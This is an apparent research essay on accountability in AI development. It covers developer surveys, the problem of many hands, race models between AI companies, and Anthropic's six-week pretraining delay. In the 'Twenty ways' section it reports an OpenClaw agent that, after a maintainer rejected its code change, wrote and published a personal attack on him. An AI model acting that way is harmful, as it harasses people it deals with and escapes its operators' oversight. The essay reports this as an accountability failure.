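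Required approval can also fail. Choudhuri and colleagues warn that developers may "rubber-stamp" work they no longer understand, and recommend holding developers accountable for how they reviewed the work as well as for what they shipped. This form of process accountability would give developers a reason to read the code before approving it.

These findings concern developers' use of AI tools, not the safety of the AI models they build. A developer who writes every line by hand could still be working on a dangerous system. The survey also came from a single company and collected all its data at one time, so it cannot establish that feeling accountable caused anyone's reluctance.

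### Can accountability make developers too cautious?

In a 2026 dissertation drawing on five studies, Bartsch found that accountability had benefits, including better code, more cautious design and demands for clearer communication within projects. But Bartsch also concluded that strong perceived accountability may hinder innovation by making developers overly risk-averse in their choices. Schmidt similarly warns in a dissertation that too much pressure may discourage exploratory designs. The two warnings are not independent, because Bartsch and Schmidt worked together on the design survey.

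Both warnings are reasonable predictions, but none of these studies counted abandoned ideas, missed features or late products. Calling a design *overly* cautious also requires some idea of how much caution would be right, which a survey about preferred designs doesn't provide. In the earlier release example, a developer who insisted on the tests would be making the right choice for everyone affected, even if they looked obstructive to a company that expected to bear only a tenth of the harm. If the tests cost more than the harm they prevented, the same insistence would be excessive.

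Some of the caution that companies complain about may therefore correct a bias towards early release, and some of it is probably wasteful. A developer who expects blame for any visible failure has little reason to try an unfamiliar method, even one that might be safer than the standard method. New safety techniques are unfamiliar, so excessive caution can slow down safety work as well as other development.

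The effect may also depend on the amount of accountability. Hall and colleagues report that research across many kinds of workplace has found both helpful and harmful consequences, and they suggest looking for nonlinear relationships. For example, a developer who never has to explain anything might benefit greatly from one serious conversation about testing, but adding a sixth committee might not help at all. The Darmstadt studies don't identify the point at which more accountability starts to do harm.

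Schmidt found in another survey that developers were less sure of their role and less satisfied with their jobs when their sense of their own accountability did not match what they thought others expected of them. A company could reduce this mismatch by stating who is responsible for what, without making anyone more or less accountable overall.

Developers' behavior may also depend on whether accountability brings rewards or sanctions. Nguyen, Lins and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Rewards on Developers' Proactive AI Accountability Behavior*, argue that people do more on their own initiative when they feel competent and free to choose. They predict that rewards for accountable conduct would strengthen these feelings in AI developers and that sanctions would weaken them. They suggest bug bounties, which pay people who find and report faults, as a possible reward. A developer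 who felt trusted might document a risky decision without being asked, while one who feared punishment might write down only what the rules required.

This was a proposal, and the researchers had not yet run their planned experiment with AI developers. Their theory also suggests that rewards may not always help, because a reward that feels like pressure can reduce people's sense of freedom, much as a threat does. For example, a bonus for reporting faults might work well, but requiring ten reports a month to earn it might lead developers to submit trivial ones.

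### From a message on a screen to a safer product

The Darmstadt findings suggest a chain in which a message makes developers feel more accountable, developers who feel accountable choose more cautious designs, and those designs cause less harm. The researchers have good evidence for the first link because they assigned the messages at random. The evidence for the second comes from a separate survey, which found an association between feeling accountable and stated preferences. They did not test the third, and no study followed the same developers from the message to a finished product.

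Effects also shrink as they pass along a chain. Suppose, with invented figures, that a message raises perceived accountability by 0.4 standard deviations, and that each standard deviation of perceived accountability shifts developers' preferred designs by 0.3. The message would then shift preferred designs by

0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 standard deviations,

even if the whole of the second relationship were causal. If only half of that shift survived in the designs that developers actually built, 0.06 would remain, which would be very hard to detect in an ordinary company.

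Developers probably can't do everything they said they would like to do in the design survey, because other people also have a say. A developer may prefer a system that asks for approval before acting, but a product manager may have promised customers one that does not. Developers on a large model might each control only a small part of it.

There is no measurement of delay either. Bartsch and colleagues observe that better code often takes more time and slows a project down, which is plausible, but they didn't time any projects. Without such figures, a company cannot weigh how much accountability slows development against how much it improves safety. More careful developers might even finish sooner, because they would spend less time on repairs.

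Bartsch and colleagues recommend long-running experiments that count bugs in actual software. A company with many teams could go further by randomly assigning some teams to explain their testing to an informed reviewer while the others follow the usual procedure. It could then record how many tests each team ran, when the team released its product and how many serious faults users then reported. It would also need to record the projects that teams dropped or simplified, since a team can avoid faults by building less. Such an experiment would provide little evidence about rare disasters, but it would measure both the delay and the change in ordinary faults on the same projects, which no existing study of AI developers has done.

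## Why do many AI developers not feel accountable for safety?

An AI system may have so many contributors that each can sincerely believe its safety is someone else's job. This is known as the problem of many hands. Suppose a chatbot gives a teenager dangerous advice about dieting. Each group involved could blame another and be partly right. The people who collected the training text can point to those who rated the chatbot's sample answers, who can point to the team that built the safety filter, who can point to the company that put the model into an app for teenagers.

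Helen Nissenbaum described the problem of many hands in 1996 as the first of four barriers to accountability in computing. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that training makes the problem worse by combining everyone's contributions in a single model. A model's refusal of a request may depend on its data, people's ratings and written principles, and no contributor could have produced it alone.

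### Whose job is it?

For a 2023 study, Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers who worked on separate modules that other people later combined. According to the summary in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), people took responsibility for the components they directly controlled and could ignore harm elsewhere in the chain. Poor records make this easier. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes a "nobody's fault" environment in which every company can plausibly blame another because few document what they did.

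Developers disagree about whether they are accountable. In interviews for *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), one participant described AI systems as "bits on bits on bits on bits", with responsibility spread among them. Divya, a developer, at first agreed that no specific group was necessarily responsible, but then said that only developers who understood the data could remove a system's bias. Manish, another developer, argued that developers could not shift responsibility onto the data.

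Developers can care about preventing harm without feeling accountable for it. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), an interview study, found that developers who were committed to preventing harm still left the main responsibility to their users. They felt more personally responsible when physical injury was possible, and this was particularly true of one developer working on healthcare.

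Experts put much more of the responsibility on developers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged who should address 24 risks from AI. For nearly all of the risks, the typical expert held developers of general-purpose models "highly" or "primarily" responsible. But "developers" in such a survey usually means companies, so an engineer could agree with every rating and still think the responsibility belonged to someone else at the company.

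Sharing responsibility can also stop worthwhile safety work even when everyone accepts a fair share. In the earlier release example, further tests cost $4 million and removed $10 million of expected harm. Suppose that n teams built the model, that each feels responsible for an equal part of the harm, and that any team running the tests must pay for all of them. A team will then run them only if

$10 million / n > $4 million,

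so n must be less than 2.5. A single team would run the tests, and either of two teams would have reason to, though each might wait for the other. With three teams, none would, even though all three agree that the tests are worth the money.

### An experiment on diluted responsibility

People may not divide responsibility that neatly. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) tests how people behave when their choices make up a smaller share of an algorithm's training data.

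The researchers ran the experiment online in 2020 with students in Frankfurt. The students completed tedious tasks to earn points, and the researchers then sorted the students into pairs. One person in each pair made 30 choices between two ways of dividing points with their partner. In each choice, one option gave the chooser at least as many points as the other option, and the researchers called it the selfish option.

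One of the 30 choices, picked at random, determined half of what the pair could earn. The other half depended on a 31st choice, made by an algorithm trained on earlier choices. The choosers knew all this before they started. The researchers randomly assigned them to groups that differed in where the algorithm's training data came from and whose pay it affected.

| Training data for the algorithm | Selfish choices, all games | Selfish choices when interests conflicted |
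|---|---|---|
| The chooser's own choices | 70.3% | 66.0% |
| Half from the chooser, half from one earlier participant | 77.3% | 80.1% |
| 1% from the chooser, the rest from 99 earlier participants | 79.2% | 80.3% |
| The chooser's own choices, but the algorithm decided for another pair | 70.9% | 68.5% |

*Results from the 127 choosers in the experiment by Klockmann and colleagues. Interests conflicted when one option was better for the chooser and the other was better for the partner.*

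When interests conflicted, people who supplied all of the algorithm's training data chose selfishly about two thirds of the time. Those who supplied half or 1% of the data chose selfishly about four fifths of the time, and both groups' difference from the first group was statistically significant.

Klockmann and colleagues included the last group in the table to test whether money explained this. Someone who supplies 1% of the data has almost no influence over the 31st payment, and might take more in the earlier rounds to make up for it. Members of the last group had no influence over their own 31st payment either, but they alone determined what the algorithm would do to two other people. They behaved much like the people who trained an algorithm for themselves, so the researchers concluded that reduced responsibility had made the other groups more selfish.

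People's influence was diluted only in the 31st choice. They still had full control over the first 30, any of which could cost their partner real money, yet they became more selfish in those choices. Feeling unimportant to the algorithm may have affected their behavior even in decisions where they had a great deal of influence.

Sharing the training with one other person had about the same effect as sharing it with 99, whereas in the arithmetic above, each team's share of responsibility keeps shrinking gradually as more teams join. But each group had only about 30 choosers, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest difference between one partner and 99.

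The main result is also less secure than it looks in the table. It weakened but did not disappear when the researchers controlled for age, gender and field of study. The participants were students dividing points and earning about €14 on average, a situation quite different from that of engineers testing a model. Nobody asked them to justify their choices, so the experiment measured the effect of feeling responsible rather than of being accountable to a forum. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) reached the same conclusion in the version published in an economics journal.

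The researchers recommend explicitly telling people whose decisions train algorithms that they are individually responsible, and suggest that companies remind employees that each decision matters. They did not test whether such a reminder would work.

### Accountability needs control

Making people feel responsible would not help much if they could not prevent the harm. Grote and colleagues built their theory of AI risk around this problem. In their account, people have control when they understand what is happening and can influence it predictably. Because control enables people to prevent harm and accountability motivates them to do so, the same people need both.

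A developer has accountability without control if an employer expects an unbiased system but the training data comes from the internet, where the developer can't control what people write. Even a highly motivated developer may fail in that situation. Earlier research that Grote and colleagues cite found that accountability caused less stress for people who had more freedom in how they did their jobs.

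Engineers who use AI tools can end up in a similar position. Alami, Paja and Tiwari (2026) interviewed 21 people at a large Danish software company for *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* and found what they call "accountability anxiety". Engineers had to answer for code that an AI tool had written, which they could do only after working out for themselves what the code did.

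In the worst cases, the person without control takes the blame for everyone else. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The safety driver in the Uber case, the only person to face criminal charges, is arguably an example.

The opposite failure is control without accountability. Senior managers may decide when a model launches and how long testers get, while engineers have to explain anything that goes wrong. Grote and colleagues give an example of managers pushing developers to the limits of what they can control. A leading safety researcher left OpenAI days after it launched GPT-4o in 2024 and accused the company of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety. The case illustrates how people who worry about safety may lack the authority to slow a release, though one departing employee's criticism does not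 establish that OpenAI's managers escaped accountability.

The two failures often occur together, because people in control can pass accountability to people without it.

### Who should answer, and who decides?

Grote and colleagues would assign accountability according to how controllable the system is. If a system is simple enough for its users to understand and leaves the final decision to them, the users can answer for the results. If it is too complex for users to understand but stops changing after training, its developers should answer for it, since they can set limits on its use. If it keeps learning in ways that even its developers cannot predict, they should answer for it only if the company gives them the means to test, monitor and restrict it. Otherwise, senior management should be accountable.

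Developers can also build systems they can control. If a face-recognition system had learned only from well-lit photographs, a company could restrict it to photographs of that kind. Grote and colleagues also describe teams that built conversational programs for Amazon's Alexa mostly with scripted rules instead of large language models. The scripts gave the teams more control over what the programs might say to strangers.

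The theory's other remedy is negotiation. Developers, users and managers would share information, agree on who controls what and who is accountable for it, and revisit the agreement as the system changed. During the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers and a public health agency used this approach for a contact-tracing tool. They chose a model that everyone involved could understand, although a more complicated one would have been slightly more accurate.

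Grote and colleagues want everyone involved in a joint decision to be accountable together, but in the Frankfurt experiment, participants who shared responsibility with just one other person made more selfish choices. Those participants never met or made any agreement, so real negotiation might work better. Even so, a committee that shares accountability without deciding who will do what could recreate the problem of many hands.

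The negotiators may also have very unequal power. A company that owns the data and the computers can refuse to give up control, and Grote and colleagues acknowledge that powerful parties usually do better in negotiations. They hope such companies will accept accountability if it becomes a shared norm. This is probably the most optimistic of the six propositions in their theory, which researchers still have to test.

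### Why developers of AI agents leave risks alone

Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM for *The Perils of Agency*. The developers were building AI agents, systems that use software tools and take actions on a user's behalf. They ranked risks to their own products and explained what they had done about one of them.

Twenty-two of the 35 said that reducing risks added engineering work, such as building and maintaining extra checks. Twelve said it reduced performance, often because the obvious way to make an agent safer is to let it do less. Ten mentioned competing business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure.

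Fifteen developers said they took limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or that they considered outside their job. One developer's agent relied on a tool with a security weakness. The team that built the tool did not consider fixing the weakness a priority, so the developer's team had to work around it.

Another developer worked on an agent that answered questions about credit cards. They took its mistakes seriously because these could be expensive for users and break regulations. But they considered behaviour that could not be reproduced to be the organisation's responsibility, saying, "I'm the tech guy."

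Eight developers raised the concern that it is unclear who is accountable for what an agent does. They disagreed about who should be. One thought an office worker should take the blame if the agent worked badly, because the agent was only a tool. Another did not want an employee to lose their job over an agent's mistake.

The numbers are counts of developers who brought up each subject in conversation, so the 20 who did not mention limited ownership may have experienced it too. Lee and colleagues recruited people at a company with an AI ethics board who had already worked on reducing risks, so developers elsewhere may pay less attention to safety.

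More developers talked about engineering costs than about ownership, which suggests that feeling accountable would solve only part of the problem. A developer may accept responsibility for a risk and still have no time to deal with it. However, 11 developers said they gave a risk higher priority when it had legal or regulatory consequences, so demands from outside the company influenced at least some of them.

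### Twenty ways for accountability to fail

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, tried to identify the conditions under which nobody can be held accountable for an AI system. They searched a database of academic publications, which returned 472 results, and analysed 15 papers. They then reanalysed 27 interviews with AI professionals they had collected for a broader project. They listed 20 conditions, each with a question for checking whether it applies to a particular system.

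The problem of many hands consists of several separate problems. Responsibility can spread between teams in one company or between companies in a supply chain. It can spread further when AI models train other models or agents create more agents. A dominant company may also be powerful enough to avoid rules that nominally apply to it.

Another condition, nominal responsibility, exists when the person officially in charge has no authority to intervene. This is close to what Grote and colleagues call accountability without control. An organisation chart would not reveal it, because the chart would still list someone as responsible.

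The interviews also produced an explanation that none of the 15 papers had covered. Some professionals did not know about the standards that applied to their work, or had never encountered them. These developers may not feel accountable because nobody has told them what they are responsible for. Training would cost less than most of the other remedies.

Nguyen and colleagues applied their questions to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent with hundreds of contributors and a licence that disclaims liability. In early 2026, an OpenClaw agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular programming library for drawing charts. When a maintainer rejected it, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent had a human-sounding online identity, and nobody could identify its operator for more than a week, which makes this an unusually clear example of control without accountability.

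The researchers found 17 of the 20 conditions in this case, but the score is hard to interpret. Three of the questions are, in effect, whether the AI system can be sued, is like a natural person, and can learn from punishment. A car would also fail those tests, yet people are still accountable for what cars do. The researchers also relied on three public sources and chose an extremely autonomous system, so they cannot say how an ordinary commercial product would score.

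### Would clear ownership solve the problem?

One remedy is for companies to decide who is responsible for each risk. *What's my role?* (2024) proposes mapping everyone's duties while a safety-critical system is still in development, and discusses giving conflicting duties to different bodies. Nguyen and colleagues agree that allocating responsibility clearly, combined with good tracking, can address its diffusion within a single organisation. In the Frankfurt experiment, too, people were less selfish when they alone had trained the algorithm.

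A team can clearly own a risk and still not prioritize it. At IBM, everyone knew which team had built the tool with the security weakness, but that team had other priorities. The owner of a risk also needs time, authority and someone who will ask about it.

Some failures have no obvious owner because they arise between components. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent completes a task only if 20 components all work, and that each works 99% of the time, independently of the others. The whole task then succeeds with a probability of

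0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Every team could truthfully report 99% reliability while the agent failed almost one task in five. Giving someone ownership of the whole agent would help, because that person could calculate its overall reliability. It would help less with the cases described in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), where technologies from different companies combine to create a risk that appears only once a customer uses them. In those cases, it may be that no single company knew enough to expect the risk. The paper recommends dividing responsibility according to what each company contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

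Accountability is hardest to assign when nobody can predict a model's behaviour. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap", because their makers cannot foresee or control everything the machines do. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), his argument is that society must either ban such machines or accept that no one is responsible for their actions.

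Clear ownership cannot close this gap by itself, because a named owner cannot honestly promise that a model will never behave in a way nobody has seen before. Safeguards may also be unreliable. Seventeen of the IBM developers worried that their controls were inconsistent, since many of these controls also used AI. If the company still punishes the owner for every bad outcome, it creates another moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

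But Matthias's two options are too stark, because people can control much of what a system does without being able to predict everything. A company that does not know exactly how its model will behave still decides how thoroughly to test it, what tools to give it, how closely to monitor it and whether to release it. Its managers can answer for those decisions, which is a form of process accountability. Nguyen and colleagues suggest two further options for systems that cannot themselves be held to account: making people liable regardless of fault, or restricting where anyone may use the system.

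A forum may still struggle to tell whether a company could not prevent a failure or did not try hard enough, so the company can conveniently claim that nobody could have predicted it. After Google's image-recognition software labelled Black people as gorillas, the company reportedly blocked the label instead of correcting the underlying error. Grote and colleagues note that outsiders could not tell whether the engineers had no better solution or the company had not given them enough resources to find one.

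The public may not accept that excuse. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants still held developers causally responsible when an AI system played a leading part in the harm. They also judged a developer who had never run safety evaluations about as harshly as one who had run them and ignored the results for profit. If people react the same way to real accidents, a company would gain little public sympathy by choosing not to evaluate its model's safety.

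## Can accountability hold up against competition between companies?

Even if everyone at a company accepts responsibility for safety, a competitor may release first and take its customers if the company spends another six weeks on tests. Employees of frontier AI companies described this pressure in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Economists study this problem with race models, games in which competitors choose between faster, riskier development and slower, safer development.

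### How a race model works

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published an influential race model in 2016. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it, each competitor chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety means slower progress. The winner's level determines the chance of avoiding a disaster that would destroy all the value of the technology.

A simplified version with invented figures has two equally capable companies. Winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. A careful winner avoids disaster 95% of the time and a hasty winner 75% of the time. Companies that make the same choice each win half of their races, but a hasty company beats a careful one 80% of the time. A hasty company with a careful rival can therefore expect

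0.8 × 0.75 × 100 = 60.

| | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 47.5 | 19 |
| Company is hasty | 60 | 37.5 |

*The company's expected payoff in the invented example.*

Each company does better by rushing, whatever its rival does, so both rush. Each then has an expected payoff of 37.5, compared with 47.5 if both had been careful, and the risk of disaster is 25% instead of 5%.

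Now suppose a regulator imposes a penalty of 15 for haste. Before the penalty, a company gains 12.5 by being hasty if its rival is careful, and 18.5 if its rival is hasty. Each company will therefore be careful if it expects its rival to be careful, and hasty if it expects its rival to be hasty. The same penalty can produce a safe race or a dangerous one, depending on what the companies believe about each other.

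A penalty of 20 makes care the better choice in both cases, but only for companies that have to pay it. If one of the two is beyond the regulator's reach, that company will be hasty and will usually win. The risk of disaster is then

0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.21.

Holding one company to account reduces the risk from 25% to 21%. Holding both to account reduces it to 5%.

The pressure to hurry also depends on what the loser gets. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* points out that a company may prefer a rival's victory to a disaster, perhaps because coming first brings little advantage. In the example, if losing to a rival that avoids disaster were worth 50, a company with a careful rival would expect 71.25 from being careful and 69.5 from hurrying, so it would have no reason to hurry even without a penalty.

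### What people did in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them up, and each participant played a company developing a technology. They analysed the choices of 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points each round: 2.4 instead of 1 against a Safe rival, and 2 instead of 0.6 against an Unsafe one. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it averaged nine rounds. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split the prize.

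Unsafe choices also built up a risk of a setback, which would cost a player everything they had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk, which was

maximum risk × (Unsafe rounds / all rounds).

The researchers set the maximum risk at 10%, 60% or 90% for different pairs. Someone with a 60% maximum who chose Unsafe in six of nine rounds would face a 40% risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their main prediction that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured with a choice of gambles, did not predict their behaviour either.

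The rules may partly explain why the higher maximum had so little effect. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a player who does the same ties and finishes with 59 points. Choosing Unsafe once wins the race and brings the total to 110.4 if there is no setback. The setback risk is only 6.7% under the 60% maximum and 10% under the 90% maximum, so the expected totals are about 103 and 99 points, and the first Unsafe choice is very attractive in both cases. Choosing Unsafe in all nine rounds under the 90% maximum gives an expected total of only about 12.

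After these results, the researchers looked for other patterns in the data and found that participants were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. For a player who was level in the race and had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence on race position is weaker, despite the paper's title. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step ahead was associated with about 25% lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result was barely significant when the analysis included the player's first choice (p = 0.048) and not significant when it didn't (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated association was reversed. The link with a rival's behaviour is more consistent, but the study did not randomly assign participants to reckless rivals, and earlier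 events in a race could have influenced both players.

The setback resembles one part of accountability, a consequence for the actor. Participants could also see each other's choices and accumulated risk, but they didn't have to explain their choices to anyone who would judge whether they were reasonable. In the experiment by Pitesa and Thau described earlier, people who expected to explain how they made a decision took fewer selfish risks. A study that combined the two designs, with some racers having to justify their choices to an informed reviewer, would show whether that effect persists under competition.

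AI agents cannot yet replace the human participants. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models play the same kind of game. Models that could recall the rules sometimes lost track of the race or miscalculated the payoffs. Describing the same game differently could also change how they played.

### Why more companies could mean more speed

The experiment always had two competitors. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model what happens when that number changes. The companies in their model are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental tasks. They assume that being first is enormously valuable and that an unsafe system could cause a catastrophe affecting every company. Each company divides limited resources between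 speed, which improves its chance of coming first, and safety, which reduces the risk of catastrophe but slows the company down.

If the industry's total resources stay the same but more companies share them, the industry spends more of them on speed and the risk rises. A simple calculation, not taken from the paper, gives some intuition. Suppose a company's chance of winning equals its share of the industry's total speed. A company with no rivals cannot improve its chance by working faster. With n equal companies, one that becomes 1% faster improves its own chance by about

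(n − 1) / n percent,

or 0.5% with two companies and 0.9% with ten. Safety work also becomes less rewarding. A company's precautions protect it only if its own system comes first, and in a field of ten that happens one time in ten.

In the model, when there are more than a certain number of companies, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. As Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), a company that drops out will still suffer if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well stay in and hope to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls a similar situation the "suicide region".

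This could explain why executives who warn about AI continue to build it. They might sincerely believe it is dangerous and still see no benefit in stopping alone. However, executives who exaggerate or underestimate the danger could behave the same way, so the model cannot establish their motives.

Economic models also differ on the effect of adding competitors. In an earlier model, Polborn (2025) found that a race needs at least two players to be dangerous, but that additional players make it less reckless. The most reckless player alone determined which levels of activity the others could settle on. Since Polborn helped to write both papers, the difference seems to come from the models' assumptions, and it would be unwise to base merger policy on either model alone.

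### When promises and threats slow a race

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a company can sometimes slow its rivals by committing to safer development. If the commitment is convincing, competitors feel less pressure to hurry and should slow down too, which can leave all the companies better off.

In the two-company example, this might work when haste carries a penalty of 15. A company that knows its rival will be careful then expects 47.5 from care and 45 from haste, so it is careful too. Without the penalty, it expects 60 from haste, so it takes advantage of its rival. A promise is therefore most useful when other companies already have some reason to be careful and mainly need reassurance.

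Companies could also make their promises conditional on each other's. Suppose each of two companies can sign a pledge to pay 20 if an inspector finds it was hasty. If both sign, each expects 47.5, compared with 37.5 if neither does. A company that signs alone expects only 19, so each would want to sign only if the other did too.

According to *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to achieve.

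In another paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two companies could restrain each other without a contract. In their model, safety research progresses at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of that research, and a disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. The companies can "pace" themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does. If either goes faster, the other can respond by racing.

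The result depends on four quantities. The effective hazard λ summarises how dangerous it is to race. Safety research advances at speed g, as a fraction of the companies' top speed. A company's profits grow with its own capabilities at rate α and shrink with its rival's at rate β. Companies that start level with each other and with safety research can keep pacing only if

λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β).

But constant racing also remains stable as long as

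λ ≤ (1 − g) × α.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, these thresholds are 0.5 and 1. Below 0.5, racing is too profitable for restraint to last. Above 1, racing is so dangerous that a company would slow down even if its rival didn't. Between the two, the companies could settle into either racing or restraint. In Fudenberg and Koh's example from this middle range, a leader whose rival keeps racing would earn only about 1.5% less by slowing down, but that is enough to keep it racing. Faster safety research would lower both thresholds, making restraint easier to sustain.

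Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that can hide a new model until release can build up a lead before its rival notices. In the middle range, pacing may then survive only if the delay between building and release is short enough. Outside inspectors who reported on unreleased models could help rivals notice sooner. However, *Racing to Ruin* contains a case where faster detection initially makes matters worse, because each company prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop.

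Retaliation by a rival is a sanction but not accountability in Bovens's sense, because the company that broke away never has to explain itself. The retaliation may also endanger everyone else. A regulator's fine would avoid that problem if it applied to every serious competitor.

The threat of a fine or damages claim can do little to prevent a disaster that would destroy the company. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that well-designed liability could still deter unsafe releases, because smaller accidents and total catastrophes stem from the same kind of failure. Precautions that a company takes to avoid paying for smaller accidents would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. That seems plausible for some failures, but a company could become very good at preventing ordinary accidents without learning much about the rare ones.

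### When rules make a race worse

A rule intended to slow AI development can also make it more dangerous. Governments could limit the computing power or other resources available to each company, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues this always delays AGI. It also reduces the risk of catastrophe when many companies compete, but increases the risk when only a few do, because companies that would have had enough resources for both speed and safety put less into safety. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and giving the remaining ones more support.

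The timing of a rule matters too. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, checks on companies' research slow the race during development but create instability near the end, when one company might break out ahead of the others.

Rules can also do harm by delaying something useful. If a faster approach lowered the chance of avoiding disaster from 95% to 94.9% but gave patients an important treatment a year earlier, banning the faster approach might be a mistake. The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can help explain when companies will slow down. It cannot determine how long a delay would be worthwhile, because it includes the companies' profits but not what patients and other customers lose by waiting.

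### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that it had unilaterally postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns general abilities from an enormous amount of data. The company's existing models remained available.

In an essay quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei said Anthropic wanted time to improve the security of its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said that no safety or security incident had prompted the pause. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to safety-related projects, as Rojas (2026) reported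 in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

The six-week delay may have little effect on how soon dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a model-based estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The group thinks this is a slight underestimate. The estimated effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

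The same group expects more from another step Anthropic announced. For 14 days after training each new frontier model, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that if this continued while AI takes over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently support its assumptions.

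These estimates measure how much later dangerous capabilities would arrive, but Anthropic's delay was not mainly meant to postpone them. If the extra work prevented someone from stealing the model, the six-week delay could be worthwhile even if the capabilities arrived only two days later. Nobody outside the company can yet judge whether the work will succeed.

The six-week delay might also influence other companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a responsible company can start a "Race to the Top". Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and Amodei says those companies then become much more interested in them. Customers and journalists can have a similar influence. A company that accepts the delay offers better evidence of its intentions than one that only promises to be careful. Amodei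 calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

However, rivals would respond as they do in the economic model only if they believed the commitment, and they cannot easily check when Anthropic would otherwise have started pretraining. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an insider would probably expose a false announcement. Even a real delay doesn't bind Anthropic to delay the model after this one, and the company had already dropped an earlier commitment to pause.

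Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Anthropic's strategy of competing for the lead because it encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to adopt Anthropic's safety practices, which he considers far from adequate. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the field, but argues that a leading company has more influence over the others. Nobody knows how fast the other companies would have moved without Anthropic, so nobody can measure this trade-off.

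Investors did not obviously punish the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, and investors may have been reacting to something else. If they don't mind such delays, other companies can copy Anthropic with little risk to their share price. But the delay would then be less convincing evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, because a company that cared little about it could do the same.

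Anthropic volunteered its explanation, and no forum had required the delay or could have punished the company for starting on time, so this was restraint rather than accountability. A board or regulator could still use the explanation to ask specific questions in January, such as what has changed in the company's security and which tests the new model must pass before training begins.

### Can competitors legally agree to slow down?

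A joint slowdown would remove the main disadvantage of slowing down alone, but it could be illegal. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they offer customers. A company may freely postpone its own product, but if several companies agree to postpone theirs, customers may wait longer for better products with no competitor to turn to.

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and need government support. Within a day, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's xAI publicly backed the idea of slowing down (Parekh, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, 2026).

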